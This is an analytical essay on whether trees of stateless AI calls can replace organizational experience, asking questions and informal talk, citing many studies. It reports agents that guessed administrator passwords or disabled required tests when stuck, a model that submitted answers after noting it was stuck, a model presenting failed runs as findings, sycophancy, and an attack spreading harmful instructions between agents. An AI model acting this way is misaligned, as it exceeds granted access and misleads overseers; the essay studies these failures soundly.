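The scoring makes this look worse than it is, because an answer counts only if it meets every requirement of its task (*From Context to Skills*, 2026). CL-bench has 31,607 requirements, or about 16.6 per task. If a model met each one with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve a task with probability p¹⁶·⁶. A score of 23.7 percent then corresponds to p = 0.917, so the model could be meeting nearly 92 percent of the requirements. Newer models probably score higher, but the arithmetic still applies to real work, where a supervisor may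 reject a report over one missed local rule.

General knowledge can be an obstacle. *CLBench-V* (2026), which extends such tests to images, notes that models given the same material differ in how well they avoid overriding it with prior knowledge. A call may apply the definition of "critical" that most hospitals use, even when the prompt contains this hospital's own. New employees also bring habits from previous jobs, but they have months to unlearn them, while each stateless call starts with the same habits.

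### Developers who know their own code

The best-known trial of AI on work that people know well is only indirect evidence about models, because it measured people using AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterward still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

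AI slowed the developers more on tasks they already knew well. They also reported that the tools lacked the unwritten project knowledge that they relied on. In an August 2025 follow-up, METR gave 18 tasks from the same projects to an AI agent working alone. Its code often did what the task required, but none of the solutions that METR checked by hand was ready to use, because of problems such as missing tests and poor formatting.

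The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the original trial who took part again needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, while new recruits needed an estimated 4 percent less. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do some of their tasks without AI, which probably hid part of the benefit. The change shows that AI can become useful to a project's insiders without having years on the project itself, but not how much more useful it would be with that experience.

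AI agents' work on public projects shows a pattern that looks like learning on the job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents proposed to make programs run faster. Projects accepted 37 percent of these changes when the agent was new to the project, and 70 percent when they had already accepted 20 or more of the agent's changes. Huckman and Pisano similarly found that surgeons did better at hospitals where they had operated more.

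But the agents had not necessarily learned anything. Some projects welcome AI contributions and others rarely accept them, so a long record of accepted work on a project is partly a sign that the project welcomes them. One owner accepted an agent's change after 18 minutes without a comment. On another project, a change to how a program drew large terrains received no reply, and the request closed after a week. A fair test of learning would compare an agent that keeps its earlier work on a project with a copy of the agent working on the same project without it.

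### An employer's own standard

In its October study, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against what it expects of its staff.

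Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean 65 percent of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. But it had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

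In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center, which fits the idea that models can match a skilled outsider before they match an insider.

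The errors that Epoch describes have more than one cause. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in an experiment so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Any careful researcher should catch that, whether or not they have worked at Epoch. Fable 5.1, by contrast, received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. That error looks more like a lack of tacit knowledge of the house style, which the examples contained but did not convey. Giving capable new employees the same material and grading their work the same way would show how many of the points the models lost come from inexperience at Epoch.

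### Writing the history down

A supporter of trees can reply that an organization's history is more text, which calls can look up. Suppose a project has 10,000 past changes, each with 2,000 tokens of code and discussion. The full record is 20 million tokens, or 200 contexts of 100,000 tokens. If each of 2,500 leaves read the full record, the tree would process 50 billion tokens to answer one question. If a search gave each leaf the five most relevant entries, the total would be 25 million. A new employee reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours to read the full record, and would forget most of it. With good search, reading is therefore less of a burden for the tree than for the employee.

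Knowing what to look up is harder. The buyer remembered the four-month wait when she saw the name of pump B's maker, without searching for delivery problems. A leaf that has to find the price of tubing has no reason to search for late deliveries. The overseer's manual could require a search of past purchases for every supplier's name, but somebody has to think of each such rule. Searching too widely also brings up records that don't help. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems on real project histories, grades past changes by how much they help with a new task, and treats those with only superficial overlap as mainly noise.

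Even a perfect search can't find what nobody recorded. Files usually contain a team's decision, but less often its reasons or the options it rejected. A smaller version of this problem occurs within a single project. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's agent Codex keeps notes as it moves from one context to the next and can search its earlier contexts, since a summary may omit why an attempted fix failed. Calls do all their work in text, so a tree could save a fuller record of its own work than most hospitals keep. That record still wouldn't include the eleven years before the tree arrived, or what the storekeeper said over lunch.

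Collins's categories help show how much of the gap records could close. Interviews and better notes can capture relational knowledge once somebody realizes that it matters. The laser's short lead is harder to capture, because the builders couldn't describe a condition they didn't know about. A house style or a team's sense of what counts as finished is partly collective knowledge, and a call may need hundreds of examples with corrections to learn it.

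### The same model with and without the record

The direct test would compare the same model on the same tasks with and without a real project's full history. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) proposes a simple version that freezes a project at a certain date, turns later changes into tasks, and compares agents with and without knowledge drawn from the frozen project. Its experiments test only the agent without that knowledge.

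A fuller version would use private projects, because a model may already know the history of public ones. The tasks would keep the vague wording in which employees first received them, and the project's own staff would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Khatri estimated that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. The model would attempt each one under four conditions:

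- It has the current files but no history.
- It also has the usual short context file.
- It has the full record, including messages and rejected proposals, and a way to search it.
- It has the full record plus the entries that a longtime employee considers relevant.

Longtime employees and capable newcomers would do a sample of the same tasks, and the newcomers would get the same hand-picked entries as the model. If the model matched the longtime employees using the searchable record, written history could replace years on the job for that kind of work. If it needed the hand-picked entries to match them, the main difficulty would be knowing what to look up. If it fell short even with those entries but the newcomers succeeded, that would suggest the model lacked skill. If the newcomers also failed, that would suggest the longtime employees were using knowledge that nobody had written down.

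## Whether a call can send back a badly posed subtask

Suppose a leaf in the tree that compares infusion pumps has to find which of two pumps has the lower failure rate, and receives pointers to both makers' reliability reports. Maker A counts every event that takes a pump out of use, including weak batteries, cracked cases and false alarms, and reports six failures a year per 100 pumps. Maker B counts only faults that stop the drug from flowing, and reports two. Only one of A's six failures stops the drug from flowing, so by B's definition pump B fails twice as often as pump A, although its published rate is a third of A's.

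A hospital engineer who got this question from the buyer could ask her which failures she cares about, or object that the two rates shouldn't be put in one table. He could renegotiate the job, offering to compare only the faults that stop the drug if she can wait until Friday for maker A to break down its figures. If maker A refused, he could escalate the problem to the head of department, who could make the breakdown a condition of the order.

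A leaf in a bare tree can only return an answer. If it compares the two rates directly, it returns "pump B, which fails a third as often", and nothing in this precise answer indicates a problem to its parent. The problem is even harder to spot if the parent gives each report to a separate leaf, because neither leaf sees both definitions. The leaves then return "six per 100" and "two per 100", both accurate. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives a simpler example. Two agents are each given the type of one connector, and each estimates a 50 percent chance that the two connectors match. Combining these estimates cannot show whether the connectors match, but exchanging the types can. Likewise, the leaves would have to return each maker's definition along with its rate.

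A leaf could still write in its answer that the question makes no sense, but designers often discourage this. In one of their team designs, Tran and Kiela told each agent to think only about its own step, and the agent that combined the answers not to try to solve the question itself. Debating agents in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had to give their best short answer even if they were unsure. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by contrast, recommends telling every helper when to stop and report uncertainty.

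### How people handle unclear instructions

Employees sometimes protest by working to rule, which means doing exactly what the rules and their job descriptions require. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers could snarl the city's traffic by obeying every regulation. The tactic works because written instructions leave out much of what workers normally supply.

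Calls also fill in what their instructions leave out, so they aren't working to rule. But a leaf would assume the usual meaning of "failure", as it would with "critical" in the incident reports, while the hospital's engineer knows what "failure" means on his wards.

But employees don't always speak up. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that many organizations teach their staff to keep quiet, because managers fear negative feedback and tend to believe that they know best. In interviews they published with Patricia Hewlin in 2003, 85 percent of 40 employees said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample was small, and the figure doesn't measure how often people stay silent. Still, an engineer who has already annoyed the buyer by asking about batteries might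 say nothing about failure rates.

Crowd workers are closer to calls, since they usually know nothing about the project behind a task. In *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017), 167 Mechanical Turk workers rated the instructions of 135 real tasks. The instructions averaged 4.1 out of 5 for clarity, but the workers' confidence that they could answer correctly averaged only 3.6. About 77 percent of the people who posted the tasks didn't explain what would make them reject the work. Wu and Quinn also varied the instructions of one task and concluded that workers cope with flawed instructions better than many people assume.

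This is mildly encouraging for trees, though the tasks were short and Wu and Quinn had removed the obviously unanswerable ones. Crowd workers can also abandon a confusing task and choose another, which a call can't do.

### Ways to let a call object

Designers can restore some of the engineer's options. The table estimates how many tokens this would take for one leaf that detects the problem after reading 50,000 tokens, in a tree with 2,500 leaves and two levels above them. It assumes that a question takes 200 tokens and the record of each call above the leaf takes 10,000.

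| Mechanism | Extra calls | Extra tokens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply meaning "cannot answer as posed" | One, to try the revised question | About 50,000, because the new call starts reading again | The parent has to know how to fix the question |
| Follow-up messages | None, if the system saves the leaf's state | A few hundred per exchange | Each exchange takes up room in the parent's context |
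| The parent's question, included with every subtask | None | 200 per leaf, or 500,000 for all leaves | It improves the leaf's guess but can't change the question |
| Reasoning about the calls above | At least one | About 20,000 | It can't find a decision that nobody has made |

The last mechanism uses the reflection command, which is near the top of Ought's ladder of designs. In Ought's example, a call has to determine which unit would be most useful to its parent. It starts a new call that reads the records of its ancestors, the calls above it in the tree, and infers the answer without asking the parent. Ought expected this to replace some communication, as long as what members keep in their heads matters little compared with what they write down, a condition that stateless calls meet better than people do.

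*Ask on Demand* (2026) uses a similar method between agents that work in parallel. The system answers one agent's question using another agent's completed records, without interrupting the second agent. It may reply that the records don't contain the answer.

In the pump example, the ancestors' records would show that the hospital wants equipment for its wards. A careful call might infer that faults that stop the drug matter most. But if the hospital cares just as much about how often pumps are out of use, the records won't show it unless somebody has said so. The call also can't get maker A's breakdown.

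Objections also take up space in the parent's context. If each of a parent's 50 leaves sends one 100-token question and gets a 100-token reply, the exchanges use 10,000 of its 100,000 tokens, enough for five 2,000-token answers. The parent may not know the answer either, because the question it was given mentioned only "risks". It then has to send the objection up another level while its other branches wait, and the top call needs some way to reach a person at the hospital.

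### When a question is worth its cost

A call should ask if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that it has misread the subtask, L is the loss if it has, and c is the cost of asking. This assumes that the answer will clear up the misreading. If the parent can answer only half of such questions, the benefit is half as large.

Suppose a question to the parent costs five cents, and a question to a nurse costs $10 of her time. If misreading "failure rate" could lead the hospital to choose the wrong pump, a misreading might cost $5,000 on average. With a 2 percent chance of misreading, the expected loss is $100, so even asking the nurse is worthwhile. For a leaf that reads 20 of the 600 incident reports, a misreading might cost only $50, so at the same 2 percent chance the expected loss is $1. That leaf should ask its parent but not the nurse.

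A 2 percent risk is small for a single call but not for a tree. With 100 independent subtasks, the chance that calls misread at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

If calls catch four out of five misreadings by asking questions, the risk per subtask falls to 0.4 percent and the chance of at least one misreading falls to 33 percent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so one bad instruction can spoil thirty answers, and asking about it once can fix them all.

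Sometimes a call can look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests this choice on a purchasing task much like the hospital's. An agent must find the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but nobody has told it the deadline. It can search packets of documents, some of which contain the deadline among outdated drafts and requirements from other purchases. It can also do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, or ask a person who isn't always available.

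But all these rules require an estimate of p. A leaf that hasn't detected the two definitions would estimate its chance of misreading as near zero and never ask.

### Whether models notice what is missing

Tests on software tasks suggest that the main difficulty is noticing that a task is badly posed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had a model shorten them, removing details such as error messages. A second model, given the full report, played the user. Without explicit encouragement, the agents almost never asked the user anything. When the instructions made asking compulsory, success rates rose by up to 74 percent compared with working from the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-report performance, but its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75.

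The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened report and let them decide whether to ask. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a shortened report, followed by how often they asked needlessly about a full one. The mild prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild prompt: missed / needless | Strong prompt: missed / needless |
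|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have missed later ones. The Sonnet models also asked better questions, because they explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there.

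Many gaps become visible only after the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with three to five such gaps in each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that didn't define "quick". An agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, and 39 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks its rate fell from 69 to 9 percent, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67 to 1 percent.

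A task counted as solved only if the agent had filled every gap. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps. At that rate, an agent facing four independent gaps would find all four in about one attempt in seven. The probabilities would multiply in the same way in a tree that spreads gaps over many leaves.

Trinh and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 ask questions from the task description alone, without access to the database, and the share of gaps it found fell to 11 percent. The top call in a tree is in much the same position when it splits a question before any call has read the documents, so it can't clear up every ambiguity in advance. *MAC* (2025) describes systems in which the managing agent, the specialists, or both ask the user questions. These results favor letting the leaves ask too, with a filter so that thirty of them don't send the same question.

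Newer products do stop to ask questions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company that summarized the study, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent. Only 13 percent of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35 percent were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. These sessions also had a person available, whereas a leaf has only its parent to answer its questions.

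### Questions between agents

Agents don't reliably question each other when the design leaves it to them. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes two copies of GPT-4o mini that each held six private clues to a logic puzzle. They announced clues to each other for seven turns, never asked for a specific fact, and got one of the 12 cells right. This is a single case with a weak model, but Cemri and colleagues also list failing to ask about an unclear request as a failure in larger systems.

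A separate checker can ask on the agents' behalf. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, first examined 824 records of agents passing work to one another and sorted the errors into four kinds:

- In 37 percent, a wrong or garbled result passed as correct.
- In 29 percent, a necessary detail was missing.
- In 27 percent, the two sides used a name or term for different things.
- In 7 percent, the task went to an agent that wasn't suited to it.

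They then trained a small model to read each message between agents and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask, and what to ask. Across five tests, it raised the average scores of four existing systems by 3.3 to 3.5 points. GPT-5 in the same role raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points but cost more. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model added 8 percent to the running time and about 5 percent to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29 and 34 percent. Part of the gain may come from hints, since a pointed question from a stronger model can reveal where the mistake is.

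A single question resolved 82.5 percent of the cases with missing details, but only 58.3 percent of those in which a term had shifted its meaning. The two definitions of "failure" are a case of the second, harder kind. Each leaf's message looks complete, so the checker would have to consider that the same word might mean two things.

After a question reveals a mistake, the parent can correct the same call or start a new one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) give a reason to start a new one. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time to 15 models. Scores were on average 39 percent lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. On coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 31 points out of 100 when the model first tried to answer in the opening fifth, and 64 when it waited until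 the last fifth. Models that guessed early tended to build on their wrong answers, even after they received the missing facts.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 points when the pieces were spread over several turns, 77 when a final message repeated them all, and 91 when a new conversation began with the same pieces in one list. So a call that keeps nothing has an advantage here, because its replacement starts without the first guess. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may recover better. If they don't, a parent should send a follow-up message when a leaf asks a question before answering, and send the corrected subtask to a fresh call when the leaf has already guessed.

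### Objecting without a career to protect

Calls have no bosses who can hold back a promotion, so they lack the fear that Morrison and Milliken's interviewees described, but training can similarly keep them from objecting. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and much less to judge when a question needs clarifying. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and another in which agents tended to invent missing inputs instead of asking for them.

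Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Human raters, and the models trained on their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Approval in training can therefore affect a call's answers somewhat as a boss's approval affects an employee's, even without fear.

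In a tree, pressure can also come from the calls below. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites experiments in which apparent agreement among peers more easily misled agents that had been right than corrected agents that had been wrong. If thirty leaves all treat the makers' rates as comparable, a parent that had begun to doubt this may drop its objection.

Some models detect a problem and carry on anyway. In 45 percent of the Opus 4.6 cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. The GPT models more often failed to detect that anything was missing, and encouraging them to report problems would not fix that.

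*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents give up on jobs they can't finish alone. It took software repairs that an agent could normally complete and added obstacles, such as making the program's files impossible to edit. Eight models made 19,371 attempts. When only outside help could solve the problem, agents gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6 percent of runs, usually within a few steps. But in a third of the runs they kept trying until they had used all 80 allowed steps. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests that their repair had to pass.

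Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share of runs with requests for unsafe actions after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. The tool also made it clear to the models that they could leave the task unfinished, so much of the earlier persistence was probably a response to what the task seemed to demand. The tool made almost no difference for one Qwen model that rarely used it, and it led to a few premature handoffs. In 36 percent of the handoff reports, the agent only partly described its progress and what it had checked, which a fresh call would need to continue.

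Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues gave a Qwen model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on databases also improved its questions about software, and training only on software improved its questions about databases. A company can't retrain all its staff this way, though it can encourage them to speak up.

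An objection is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in Shen and colleagues' consulting teams the other agents worked around those that refused to take part. A tree could avoid this by requiring a parent that receives an objection to revise the question or pass the objection up before combining answers. The leaf's objection to the two definitions would then reach a call that can ask the hospital which failures it wants to count.

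## Whether work depends on talk outside the official hierarchy

An objection from a leaf about its question goes up to its parent. In the purchasing department, the nurse instead warned a storekeeper, who doesn't report to her, about pump B's tubing. A bare tree has no lateral messages (messages that don't pass through a common superior). Whether it needs a substitute depends on what people use lateral messages for.

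### The company behind the chart

Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, map who talks to whom in companies. They distinguish an advice network (whom people ask about technical problems), a trust network (with whom they share delicate information) and a communication network (with whom they regularly talk about work). They ask employees questions such as whom they go to for help at least once a week, and count a tie only if both people report it.

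At one computer company, the chief executive put Tom Harris in charge of a strategy task force. Many colleagues relied on Harris for technical advice, but within two months the group was deadlocked. Maps of who trusted whom linked him to only one colleague. The chief executive added a second leader whom people trusted, and the group made significant progress over the next two months. Krackhardt and Hanson found that managers could often describe the ties of the five or six people closest to them but were usually wrong about everyone else's.

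These are consultants' case histories, with invented names and no comparison groups. They show that organization charts leave out a lot, but not how much of the work depends on what they omit. They report that, among 24 branches of a bank, those with two-way communication between people of all levels were 70 percent more profitable than those where communication went one way between superiors and staff. The comparison is mostly between supervisors who answered their tellers and supervisors who didn't, so it supports follow-up messages within a hierarchy more than talk outside it. The number of ties alone did not distinguish the most profitable branches.

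The layout of a building also affects who talks. Thomas Allen of MIT found in the 1970s that technical conversation between engineers falls off steeply as the distance between their offices grows, with about 50 meters as the critical distance for weekly contact. He returned to the subject in *Architecture and communication among product development engineers* (1997). Distance may not explain the whole decline, since companies tend to seat people together when their work requires them to talk. Allen also identified "gatekeepers", who carried ideas to colleagues who could use them, often without the gatekeepers' managers realizing it.

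The pandemic provided a better test. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied Microsoft's US employees before and after the company sent its office workers home in March 2020. According to *When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021), the study covered over 61,000 people, and 18 percent of the staff had already been working remotely. That group lived through the pandemic without changing where they worked, so the researchers subtracted the change in their habits from the change among similar colleagues who had just left the office.

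Remote work at Microsoft reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter, so a share of 20 percent, for example, would have fallen to 15. Employees also added new collaborators more slowly and formed more ties within their own groups. Yang and colleagues expected that sharing new information would become harder, which is plausible, but their data included no measure of work quality, and they did not show that Microsoft's products suffered.

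### Overlapping groups and long routes

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander gave a more general reason to distrust tree structures. He compared cities that had grown over centuries with planned ones such as Brasília. In a tree, two groups can overlap only if one contains the other. A semilattice, as he called it, also lets groups overlap partially, as long as the part they share counts as a group too.

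One of his examples is a street corner in Berkeley, where a newspaper rack stands in the entrance of a drugstore near a traffic light. People waiting for the light read the headlines, and some buy a paper. The rack therefore belongs to both the store and the crossing, and a plan that divided the corner into shops and streets would cut one of those links. Similarly, Pump B's tubing belongs under both cost and risk, but it appeared only under cost in the purchasing example's tree.

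With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 groups of two or more. If groups can overlap freely, there can be over a million, because 20 elements have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Alexander extended the argument to government, using Edward Banfield's account of politics in Chicago. Authority there formed a tree on paper, but actual control over each decision depended on who cared about it, what they had at stake and which favors they could trade.

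Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, objected that even an ordinary grid of streets doesn't fit Alexander's definition, and that his units keep changing, from traffic lights to people to whole neighborhoods. Their criticism defeats his claim to have found the mathematical structure of cities, but a tree still can't represent things that belong in two places. The large number of possible groups is no reason to want them all. Alexander himself warned that "a garbage can is full of overlap", so designers still have to find the overlaps that matter.

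In a tree of calls, the cost of missing overlaps depends on the length of the route between leaves. In a binary tree of depth d, two leaves on opposite sides of the root are 2d steps apart, d up and d down. Slightly more than half of all pairs of leaves are in this position. A bare tree's leaves have also ended by the time their answers reach the top, so the root is the first call that could notice a conflict between them. If each step up involves a summary that keeps a given detail with probability s, both of the conflicting details reach the root with probability

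s²ᵈ.

A binary tree needs 12 levels to hold 2,500 leaves. With s = 0.9, the chance that both details arrive is 8 percent. If every parent has 50 children, the tree needs only two levels and the chance rises to 66 percent. Wide trees lose less on the way up, but each parent has to spot a conflict among 1,225 pairs of answers. The formula also gives every detail the same chance of survival, but the crucial fact about pump B's tubing was lost at the first step.

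If every leaf messaged all the others, the messages would overflow their contexts. With 2,500 leaves each sending a 100-token note, every leaf would receive about 250,000 tokens, more than twice what fits in a 100,000-token context. A shared board would store those 250,000 tokens only once, and a leaf could search it for the few notes that concern it, provided it knew what to search for.

### What copies still need to tell each other

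Informal talk has several functions, and copies of one model don't need all of them.

| Function | In the purchasing department | In a tree of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who knows something | The buyer asks around until somebody names the right engineer | All copies have the same general knowledge, so a list of what each has read could do this |
| Noticing conflicts between subtasks | Two colleagues discover over coffee that their figures don't match | Still necessary |
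| Repairing gaps in the plan | The engineer raises the old pumps' batteries, which were nobody's job | Still necessary, though a message to the parent may be enough |
| Building trust | The nurse speaks frankly to a storekeeper she has known for years | Unnecessary, but a call must still judge whether a message is correct |
| Spreading rumor and favor | Staff repeat a story about a pump that failed, and friends of the salesman defend him | Calls have no favors to trade, but unchecked claims can still spread |

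Conflicts between subtasks are the hardest problem to handle without lateral messages. Suppose one call estimates servicing costs and counts only spare parts, because it read that the hospital's engineer repairs the current pumps. Another call assesses risks and treats a broken pump as a minor problem, because it read the maker's brochure, which offers repairs within 24 hours under a service contract. Both answers are reasonable, but the top call then recommends a pump using a price that excludes the contract and a risk estimate that assumes it.

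Copies of the same model may have fewer of these conflicts than people do. When their instructions leave something open, two copies will often make the same guess, while a nurse and an accountant might not. But copies that read different documents can still make different assumptions, and if two copies make the same wrong guess, talking to each other won't reveal it.

Trust is less important between copies because they have no reason to expect another copy to use private information against them. Harris's task force stalled because its members didn't expect him to look after their interests. Calls that share an aim wouldn't have this problem, but they may trust each other too much and accept each other's mistakes.

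### Experiments with messaging between agents

Researchers have begun to vary which model agents may talk to each other. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four common arrangements: layered, centralized, decentralized, and shared message pool. A bare tree is layered, and a shared board is a message pool.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of lateral messages. In each of 200 tasks, a lead agent and up to five workers had to rebuild a program using only its documentation and how it behaved when they ran it. Workers saw only their own subtasks and normally reported only when they finished. In some runs, every agent also had a tool for messaging any other running agent. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, of which Sol is the strongest and Luna the weakest. The scores below are out of 100, with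 95 percent margins of error, for teams whose leads could delegate planning, coding and checking.

| Lead and workers | Messages between workers, per task | Workers' messages that failed | Change in score with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 0.7 | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 0.2 | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 0.3 | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra and Luna | 0.3 | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
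| Luna and Luna | 0.3 | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

Messaging didn't measurably help any team, and it clearly hurt teams with Luna workers. About half of those workers' messages failed, usually because the workers misused the tool or addressed an agent that didn't exist. Leads on these teams answered only 9 to 20 percent of their workers' questions, compared with 74 percent on the all-Sol team.

This is weak evidence against lateral talk because the workers rarely messaged each other. They sent 10 to 14 messages per task to the lead and less than one to each other. Telling Sol workers to treat one another as collaborators raised the number of messages between them only from 0.7 to 1.0. They may have had little to discuss, since the lead had instructions to give them independent tasks. Samway and colleagues also suggest that the lead could still keep track of the whole project. All the agents also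 worked in one shared set of files, so a worker could look at a colleague's code without sending a message.

That last problem affects many such experiments. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) points out that even a sparse network works like a dense one if everyone can read a shared record. Its own test avoided this by letting agents communicate only with their direct neighbors, and it kept the model and prompts the same. Among the arrangements tested, including sequential and hierarchical ones, only the network in which every agent could reach every other achieved consensus consistently. But a tree doesn't need all its members to agree, as long as the top call receives what it needs, so this result probably overstates the tree's disadvantage.

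*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) varied only the manager's power in teams of five agents that shared a board. The teams wrote business reports about 43 laptops, with a manager who could either order up to two revisions or only comment. Five models rated the reports from 1 to 5. Teams whose manager could only comment scored slightly higher on usefulness, 4.72 compared with 4.62, and teams whose manager could order revisions used 51.5 percent more tokens. Before any revisions, the two kinds of team wrote drafts of about the same quality. The experiment doesn't test lateral messages, but it suggests that when everyone can read the same board, extra orders from above can make open-ended work slightly worse.

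More links also use more tokens. A tree of 15 agents has 14 links, while a network that connects every pair has 105. In *GoAgent* (2026), fully connected teams used far more tokens than sparse ones on school mathematics and general knowledge questions. The paper's own system groups agents and filters out unnecessary links between groups. It used 17 percent fewer tokens than the best earlier system, about as few as simple trees, and kept its accuracy high.

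On some tasks, a strong agent may gain little from working with other agents, even when they can message one another. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared a basic agent with a lead agent that had helpers, three agents working in parallel, and parallel agents that could broadcast messages to one another. On machine learning problems, none of these did significantly better than the basic agent.

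### How lateral messages spread mistakes

Links between agents can also give a wrong answer too much weight. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a run in which two connected agents reinforced each other's wrong choice. The final agent accepted it and rejected correct answers from two agents that had worked independently. In a second run, the team's answer changed from wrong to right after the researchers removed some links, and token use fell by 18 percent. In a third, removing links saved tokens but didn't improve the answer, because the remaining agents all made the same mistake. These are single cases, and random variation between runs may explain the correction in the second run.

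A simple model shows when such errors spread. If each agent contacts k others, and each of those accepts a given error with probability c, one mistaken agent misleads

k × c

others on average. The error tends to spread if this number is above 1. Suppose thirty leaves can all message each other and each accepts a false claim 5 percent of the time. One mistaken leaf then misleads 1.45 others on average, but only 0.15 if it can contact just three. Copies of one model make the outcome less predictable, since they tend to accept the same claims.

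*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) looks for networks that are reliable in normal use and keep errors from spreading. It cites an attack called Agent Smith, in which a harmful instruction spread from agent to agent through random paired conversations. In a company, rumors travel along the same informal ties as useful warnings, but a listener may know that a colleague exaggerates. A stateless call keeps no record of the sender's past messages, so it would need the evidence behind a claim, such as a pointer to the supporting document.

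### A test with planted conflicts

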